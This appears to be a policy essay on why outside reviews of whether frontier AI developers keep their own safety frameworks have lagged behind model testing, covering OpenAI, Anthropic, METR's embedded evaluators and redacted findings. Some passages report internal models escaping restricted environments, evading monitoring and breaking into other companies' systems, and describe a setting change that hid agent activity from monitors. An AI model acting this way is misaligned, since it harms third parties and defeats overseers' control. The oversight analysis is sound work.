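An outsider could now check OpenAI against two documents, its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the second in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic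 risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A model trained with too little computing power to fall under the newer framework could therefore still fall under the older one. For these reasons, a finding that OpenAI complied with the *Frontier Governance Framework* would not show that it complied with the Preparedness Framework.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

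Safety cases could eventually give outsiders something more substantial to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It set out initial guidelines on technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Because full safety cases were still a goal at that point, a reviewer could not have faulted OpenAI for not having them.

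OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. When staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it focuses on preventing misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

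*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and halts training automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An outsider could check several of these safeguards without settling any difficult question about AI. They could ask staff to issue a halt order and time the response, compare the date of each stage review with the date the model moved to the next stage, or try to reach the internet from a training environment. However, the statement is OpenAI's own description of its practices. It has a section on incident response and disclosure, but none devoted to outside review.

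OpenAI had announced its plans for outside assessors two days earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Safety frameworks can include commitments to monitoring, so the assessors may well come across evidence of whether OpenAI follows its framework.

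### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

For Google DeepMind, the Index recommends an independent audit, an executive responsible for risk, and clearer authority over decisions. It says it is still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the company's executives agreeing. This would hinder an adherence reviewer, who needs to know whose approval a release required before checking whether that person gave it.

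Meta's 2026 framework contains more detail than before on how the company identifies risks, and Meta uses bug bounties to involve outsiders in the search for catastrophic ones. The Index nevertheless recommends that Meta set up a way to audit the framework. It also says Meta has undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If that is right, it would weaken any review of whether Meta follows its framework, because reviewers depend on employees to tell them what is missing from the records.

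xAI shows why a company's claim to have implemented its framework may reveal little. In 2025, the Institute rated that framework "substantially implemented" on the basis of xAI's own survey answers. In July 2026, it found that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both findings could be correct, since a framework that requires little when a model crosses a threshold is easy to implement.

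In November 2025 the Institute credited Z.ai with a published framework, but it no longer does. It may have applied a stricter standard the second time, or the earlier entry may have been a mistake. Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, so its poor grades are not due to a refusal to take part.

The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts who graded the companies called this a "moving goalpost".

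### Security certificates

Developers report some completed outside checks of their practices, mostly in information security. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In an account of its voluntary commitments, including the Seoul pledge, Anthropic says that independent assessors evaluate how well its security controls work and that it makes the resulting documents available through its Trust Center.

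These checks resemble adherence reviews more than model tests do, because the assessor examines an organisation. But an ISO 27001 assessor compares the company with the standard, not with the company's own safety framework as an adherence reviewer would. An assessor could therefore certify a company that had never tested whether its models could help make biological weapons.

The two kinds of check can overlap on particular controls. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for the safeguards it would need at its ASL-3 level. Anyone who wanted access to the model weights would have to confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. If a security assessor sampled these access requests, an adherence reviewer might be able to reuse the records, as long as the assessor had covered the same systems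 and dates and tested the same requirement.

A certificate is weaker evidence if readers know only that the company has it. The company and the certifier agree on which parts of the business it covers, and a certificate for storing customers' data might not cover the systems used to train models. A company that cites a certificate under commitment VIII should therefore say what it covers and which promise in the framework it supports.

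### What the silence means

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer provides more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

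Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, assessors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the second level, they would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues argue for a new auditing industry, and some of them work for evaluators, so they have some interest in finding present arrangements inadequate. Even so, their description fits the record as of January. METR's later work at Anthropic, which used internal data as well as models, appears to have involved greater access, but not to have gone further in checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety framework.

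None of this can establish that a company has never had an outside adherence review. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor practice is hard to distinguish from poor transparency because companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A developer might ask a law firm to check its compliance confidentially, particularly in California, where violating its own framework can now be illegal. The lawyers would probably advise against publishing any lapses.

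A developer that had passed a demanding review would have good commercial reasons to announce it, as companies do with security certificates, so it is fairly unlikely that many favourable results are unpublished. But when a developer has reported no review, readers cannot tell from the public record whether none took place or one went badly.

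## Why model testing came before adherence review

By December 2025, outside assessments of frontier AI dealt mostly with what models could do and, increasingly, how they tended to behave. Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little work on how companies govern risk, their safety culture, or the controls around their products. Part of the reason is that outsiders can test a model as soon as it exists, but can check adherence to a safety framework only after the developer has adopted one. That can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic has had a framework since 2023.

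Researchers have described several other obstacles to adherence review. Most of their evidence comes from other industries rather than from AI developers' decisions, so it is easier to show that these obstacles exist than that they prevented any reviews.

### Who could do the work

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and in November 2025 it still listed risk assessment as a "new workstream" (METR, 2025). The British and American government institutes also work with developers by testing models before release. Developers looking for outside help therefore found organisations that were set up to examine models.

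An adherence review requires experience with both compliance reviews and frontier AI, and few firms have both. Homewood and colleagues rated evaluation firms high on AI expertise but noted that they had never conducted a compliance review, while the big accounting firms had plenty of experience with such reviews but knew little about frontier AI. These ratings are the paper's own judgments. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It was referring to assessments of models, so that shortage held back testing too.

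Low demand may also have caused the shortage, since firms have little reason to train staff for a service that nobody buys. Developers and donors seem able to expand the supply when they want to. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. By October, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A developer could also hire an accounting firm and an evaluation firm together.

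Some adherence review requires little knowledge of AI. For example, an accountant could check whether Anthropic's board received a risk report on the promised date. The lack of qualified firms is a good explanation for why demanding reviews haven't happened, but it doesn't explain well why simpler ones haven't.

### Access and leaks

To test a model, an evaluator may need only a key to the developer's programming interface, which the developer can cancel when the work ends. An adherence reviewer needs meeting minutes, internal messages and interviews, which can reveal security weaknesses or the dates of future releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone working in a developer's offices may also overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment. Even after returning the documents, reviewers still know what they have learned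 about how engineers solve a problem.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. This is direct evidence that developers worry about access, though it doesn't show that the worry led any of them to reject an adherence review.

Homewood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benaroch to show that the danger is real. It found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. The study counted third parties of every kind, not just reviewers, and the count cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many outsiders worked for those firms.

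Homewood and colleagues' main example of a reviewer misusing what they learned involves the American bank Capital One. By their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to reach the bank's data. They consider such misuse unlikely. The insider they describe worked for a cloud provider, not for an independent reviewer of the bank's policies, so the case mainly shows that anyone who inspects a system may learn how to break into it.

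Model testing also carries security risks. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used about $600,000 of credits, which nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

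The attackers in March took a credential of the kind that remote testing depends on. Charnock and colleagues argue that work on a developer's premises can be safer, because the company controls the building and the devices. Other industries already let outsiders examine very sensitive material under such conditions:

- In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The lawyers log every inspection, and no copies leave the building.
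- Banks under inspection by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.
- International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the inspected state may send someone to accompany them.
- Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

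An AI developer could adapt the last rule to stop a reviewer from moving straight to a competitor. Reviewers can also limit what their own staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

Anthropic's own conduct is harder to reconcile with the idea that access was the main obstacle. For the pilot review in 2025, the company gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An adherence review would probably need a wider range of records, but if Anthropic could share this material so that METR could check its argument about sabotage, it could presumably also have shared a distribution list or meeting minutes.

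### What a bad result would cost

When a test finds a problem with a product, the developer can often fix it. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. Developers in that position get free help. But a finding of non-compliance is about what the company did or failed to do, and it remains true after the company has corrected the fault.

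Homewood and colleagues also warn that if a review shows a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately, it may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Confidentiality agreements offer only partial protection. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order that required Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that take part bear these risks, while those that refuse keep their lapses private. A cautious general counsel could therefore advise against a review even at a company that follows its framework well.

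This explanation fits what is publicly known, but it is inferred from what companies stand to lose. The closest thing to direct evidence is the control developers have kept over publication. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. That right shows that the company wanted protection against an unwelcome text, but not that it feared a finding about adherence in particular.

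There are also reasons to doubt that fear of liability was decisive. Anthropic has published several of its own lapses, including eleven months in which its weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats. It chose the wording and timing of those disclosures, which it could not do with an outside reviewer's findings, but they still created a public record that a claimant could use. Companies also reported no adherence reviews before California made it potentially illegal for a company to break its own framework. A finding of non-compliance carried less legal risk then, although the Federal Trade Commission could already use its consumer protection powers. Liability therefore probably explains more of the reluctance today than it did in 2024.

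Developers can reduce the risk by agreeing on procedures with the reviewer in advance. They could check a draft for factual errors and publish a reply to findings they dispute. The reviewer could promise to warn the developer, where the law allows, of any legal demand for the reviewer's files, giving the developer time to ask a court to keep them confidential. Homewood and colleagues note that if a law firm does the review, legal privilege may protect its findings in many jurisdictions.

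Some of these protections, especially legal privilege and a contract that lets the developer withdraw before publication, would make the review less useful to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues mention such a contract as an option, but they accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassment, since an assessment can reassure people only if it could have found something bad.

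Reviewers also have legal worries. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who reports honestly and is then sued by a much richer developer after its share price falls. An auditor facing that risk might sensibly turn down the riskiest developers, which most need an independent check. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices. It would need careful drafting so that either the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm.

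### Cost and new frameworks

An adherence review requires paying the reviewer and takes time from managers who negotiate its terms, lawyers who oversee the documents and staff who sit for interviews. It takes longer if different teams keep the relevant records. Homewood and colleagues add that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so even a limited one may be too expensive for a small company.

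For the largest developers, cost is a weak explanation. METR said in November 2025 that each of its primary workstreams could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Checking whether one company follows its framework should cost less than that, and far less than training a frontier model. Testing also has costs, since the developer has to provide engineers, computing power and technical support.

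Companies can also keep the expense down by appointing one employee to coordinate the review, involving lawyers early and holding a meeting at the start to settle what the reviewer needs. Reviewing themselves first and fixing any problems would save the reviewer time, but it would also let staff tidy the records, so the reviewer should ask to see the results of the internal review.

A better explanation is that the frameworks are new. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and that more than half of those announcements came that year. A company that published its first framework in mid-2025 could not have had a full year of adherence reviewed before mid-2026.

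Many of these documents also left a reviewer little to check, because vague commitments are hard to check however skilled the reviewer is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria and found many elements missing or under-specified. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted its peers' best current practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

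The oldest frameworks have been in place long enough to review. Anthropic has rewritten its framework repeatedly, which makes a review more laborious but still possible, because the reviewer can apply whichever version was in force on a given date. A company might even learn more from a review while it is still rewriting its rules, because the reviewer can identify unclear clauses that need revision.

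### Staff who hold back

An employee who knows that a colleague skipped a required test might hesitate to tell a reviewer, because doing so could delay a product launch on which the value of everyone's shares depends. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups acted dishonestly when they stood to gain a collective reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may also fear that answering a reviewer's questions would break it.

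The risk that staff might say too little is a good reason to expect reviews to miss things, but it is a poor explanation for why companies have not commissioned any. A company worried about bad findings would hardly be put off by it. The evidence also comes from other workplaces, and it is mixed. Homewood and colleagues cite work suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. They also cite findings that people perform better when they expect an audit, so a review could improve adherence before the reviewer has found anything.

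A company could offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, protect whistleblowers, and tell staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements allow them to talk to the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also mention bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance. The penalties could backfire by giving employees a financial reason to hide lapses.

### What changed in 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 offer a rough way to compare these explanations. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices, and in October it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive made a similar promise in September, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's first agreements with assessors fall short of it.

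Most of the obstacles had not shrunk. Developers' records were at least as sensitive as a year earlier, and the legal risk of a bad finding had grown. The supply of evaluators had improved, as METR's new funding shows. But the more obvious change was a series of security incidents over the summer, followed by public and political pressure on the companies. This suggests that developers' reluctance had been a bigger obstacle than security or cost.

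That is an inference from timing, based on a few companies, and it concerns outside access in general rather than adherence review. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but those results need not include a finding on whether Anthropic followed its framework. Developers have become more willing to give outsiders access, but it is not yet clear that they are equally willing to let outsiders judge whether they kept their own commitments.

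### The case for testing models first

Some people might defend putting model testing ahead of adherence review. A model that explains how to culture a pathogen can cause harm, while a late test or an unsigned form harms nobody by itself. Qualified people are also scarce, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who take on work inside companies may have to move staff away from pre-release testing. A month spent attacking a model's safeguards may prevent more harm than a month spent reading meeting minutes.

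Compliance checks can also get worse over time. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, warn of Goodhart's law, people's tendency to pursue a measure for its own sake once they are judged by it. Tarn Labs' two-minute safety-case meetings would be an example. Standards bodies often take years to revise a rule, while AI capabilities can change within months, so a company might pass a careful check against requirements that no longer fit its models. Brundage and colleagues observe that even financial auditors, who have far more experience, still struggle with a focus on procedure that can lead them to miss wider problems.

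In a related argument, Cotra calls for evidence before verification. If outside investigators published their evidence, competitors could copy safeguards that work, and other scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. But this is only partly an argument for testing models, because Cotra also wants evidence about how companies manage the risk. To get that evidence, investigators have to examine the companies as well.

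Procedural failures can contribute to harm. Aviation regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work, and Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX disasters as a case in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under such an arrangement. An AI developer's safety framework similarly helps determine what happens after a test. If staff find a dangerous ability but release the model without the required filters, even a good evaluation does not protect anyone.

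A developer's safety framework also affects which external tests happen. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate". A developer could decide that no evaluator was available when testing a model would be inconvenient. An adherence reviewer could ask who made that decision and whether anyone had contacted an evaluator.

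Test results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as one-off snapshots, and note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. A conclusion that was right at the time of the test may be misleading within weeks. If a developer's framework requires it to repeat its tests after each major change, an adherence reviewer could check whether it did.

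Developers also use models internally, where customers never see them. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their restricted environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its internal models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The following month, news reports described a similar case at Meta. In each case, the harm to other companies came from a developer's internal testing rather than from a public product.

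Some weaknesses of this kind are almost impossible to see from outside. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, changing a single setting caused the company's system to mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who only sent questions to the model could not have found it.

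These incidents are strong evidence for examining companies as well as models, but weaker evidence for adherence review. A reviewer would have recorded a breach only if the company had promised, in its framework, the containment or monitoring that failed.

The shortage of evaluators is still the best practical argument for putting model tests first, but developers could largely keep tests and adherence reviews from competing for the same evaluators by dividing the work. An accounting firm could check that a required test took place, that the right person received the result and that the filters were on by the release date, while METR or a similar body examined what the test had shown. Someone would still have to be responsible for the whole review, because otherwise each reviewer might assume that the other had checked whether the test was the one the framework required.

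## Independence of evaluators who work inside the companies

Anyone who checks adherence needs access to a company's records and staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders more access to both. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

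Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's argument that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Longer reports would not solve that problem, but an outsider who can look around freely might.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) set out what such people would do. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside body but works inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff directly. Anthropic says evaluators in that position can verify that the developer "is keeping its safety commitments", which would be an adherence review or a large part of one.

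How much the public could rely on the evaluators' verdict depends on who chooses them, who pays them, what they may see, who may edit or block their reports, and who can end the arrangement. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, an evaluator might take no money from the company but see only the files its managers select, or might see everything but be unable to publish.

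### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic picks its own evaluators. By 15 October, when it announced METR's new access, Anthropic had also chosen SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI likewise chose the four organisations in its November pilot, including METR.

METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, so a company that wanted a lenient evaluator would be unlikely to choose it. But a company that chooses its evaluator also largely determines what gets examined. A biosecurity group such as SecureBio will mostly look at biology, and METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Neither has an obvious reason to start by checking whether a developer met the deadlines and obtained the approvals its framework requires.

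Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part well. It is funded mainly by donations and turns down even gifts made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. A company might worry about confidentiality when people working in its offices also advise a public authority, but this advisory work is not a sign that the evaluators are too close to the company.

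METR's operational independence is less clear-cut. AI companies give it free tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could probably buy much of that computing with its new funding, but only the companies can give it access to their internal models and records. An evaluator that has built its programme around such access has some reason to want companies to invite it back.

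Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the partnership. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. After investing that much, Accenture will presumably want to sell evaluations to AI developers for years, and a reputation for harsh findings could drive customers away. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

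Anthropic sees that experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. That is a fair reason to hire the firm to test models, but it leaves the question about dependence open. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

### What the evaluators may see

Six people from METR work at Anthropic. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has given them company hardware and office space. This is also a large commitment for METR, whose website names 27 technical staff besides its leadership.

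In earlier reviews, METR mostly had to know what to ask for. In the 2025 pilot, one of Anthropic's answers was wrong, and METR found out only because it asked a follow-up question. Someone who can search internal documents may come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Even so, access like the risk team's may not be enough for an adherence review. Several promises in Anthropic's policy concern the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff reports of noncompliance. Risk researchers would not normally see board minutes or whistleblowers' complaints, and an evaluator with the same permissions might not either. Using company hardware protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could also let the company see which files the evaluators open and which employees write to them. An employee with something awkward to report might prefer a channel that Anthropic does not run.

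OpenAI gave outsiders access in stages. In an earlier account of its work with third parties, it described three kinds of work, all concerning models or tests of models: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and scheming, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try a model on real tasks from their field.

METR's *Updates* records that by October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment, and had found new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March.

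NPR noted that OpenAI's November pilot still appears to fall well short of the access Sam Altman had promised. Both companies call their evaluators "embedded," so readers need to look at an evaluator's permissions, not the label, to know how much that evaluator could see.

### Who may edit, block or end the work

Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Under the older terms, Anthropic could still have vetoed the review that METR published on 20 October. METR also needed OpenAI's approval in June to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

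Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Unlike a veto, a redaction right does not let a company stop METR from publishing its conclusion, but it does let the company remove the reasons for it. How much this matters depends on what Anthropic may redact. Readers lose little if it may remove only product names and security details, but if it may remove anything confidential, it can remove nearly everything, because most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential.

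Anthropic set up the arrangement voluntarily, so it can presumably end it too, despite what Amodei said about permanence. Even without a veto over what evaluators publish, a company in that position could prevent further bad news by declining to renew their access after one critical report. A contract could make this harder by requiring long notice before access ends, or by letting the evaluators explain publicly why they left.

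Legislators could also require companies to accept embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for AI legislation, the third of which is embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Until such a law passes, evaluators rely on a company's promise, although Anthropic and five others have also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

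### What METR found inside Anthropic

The clearest test of these terms so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They began a month before Amodei's essay. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

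METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved held this view.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had grown since October 2025 with its earlier growth rate.

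| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

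Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the main estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An evaluator who saw only public models would have placed the company further from its own threshold of 2.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI's share matters because Anthropic's threshold requires both a doubling and a plausible case that AI automation caused it.

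Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's estimate is narrower than that because it covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on those tasks may not carry over to work where success is hard to define.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

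The redacted material concerns the most worrying part of the assessment. METR's staff saw figures on each stage of training, internal benchmark scores, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, they found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

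Mowshowitz infers that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together. METR therefore does not treat the redacted evidence as conclusive.

For comparison, METR stated in its May report on four companies that, except where noted, nobody had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The evaluators had much deeper access to Anthropic in the autumn, but the public saw a smaller share of what they relied on. Some trade-off between access and publication is probably unavoidable, because a company that shows outsiders its most valuable secrets won't want them published.

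Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, giving the same commercial reason. White added that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

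Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a company with a good reason not to publish material can still show it privately to a committee whose job is scrutiny. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is more convincing. Anthropic says it fears that competitors would learn from the evidence, but they would not learn from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic could let a few committee members read the report at its offices with an expert present, which would address the risks that the committee might leak it or struggle to interpret training data. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

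The dispute also shows how much currently depends on METR's independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, but nobody outside can fully repeat METR's assessment. A second expert who had no part in the original work could at least check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions. The AI Security Institute has the expertise and already works with Anthropic, but it also helps fund METR, so it would not be an ideal choice.

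### Risk, but not yet adherence

None of this work amounts to an adherence review. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two attempts to defeat companies' monitoring, and summaries of tests on new models, but no entry is described as a check on whether a company did what its framework required. Anthropic lists Accenture's work as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. That list doesn't include reviewing Anthropic's own conduct either, although Anthropic says in the same announcement that embedded evaluators can verify its commitments.

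The outputs of 5 November come closest. METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra compared the published assessment with Anthropic's policy and went further, concluding that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Cotra's comparison shows that outsiders can do part of an adherence review if evaluators publish their findings in the same terms as the framework. Outsiders can then tell whether the condition attached to a promise has been met, but they still need internal records to check what the company did next.

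METR's team at Anthropic could do some of this without much effort. For example, people with employee-like access could check that enough employees had received the unredacted risk report by asking around. They could also ask when managers first saw an estimate close to 2 and what those managers did next.

One argument against giving METR this job is that it might learn less about risk if engineers came to see the six evaluators as compliance officers. Engineers may speak frankly to someone who is trying to understand how fast models are improving, but much less frankly to someone who might record a breach. Amodei's proposals for legislation partly separate the two roles. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "testing and auditing" as one principle and embedded evaluators as another.

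That is a good reason to give the adherence review to a separate team, perhaps from a different organisation, with its own interviews, but not to skip the review. The embedded evaluators could still report any breach they notice, provided everyone knows in advance that they will.

### The effect of daily contact

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see things as the staff do. Financial auditors call this a familiarity threat. An evaluator may give a likeable colleague the benefit of the doubt, or stop noticing an assumption that everyone there shares. The risk is probably higher than usual in AI safety, a small field where many evaluators and company researchers know each other and worry about the same dangers.

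METR also has a stake in safety frameworks because it came up with the idea. This might make it slow to conclude that the frameworks do not work, but it might equally make it stricter than others with companies that adopt a framework and then ignore it.

METR has a policy of trying to reduce conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain in its reports. Disclosure works well for money or shares, but less well for friendship and shared assumptions, because people often do not recognise how these affect their judgment. METR did disclose one such influence, saying that concern for good relations with companies affected what it left out of its May report.

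The November assessment gives mixed evidence on whether contact with Anthropic has softened METR's judgment. Anthropic readily accepted the main finding, which suited it in one respect, since Amodei had already argued in September that AI was advancing drastically faster. But METR also published the unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold months before saying so.

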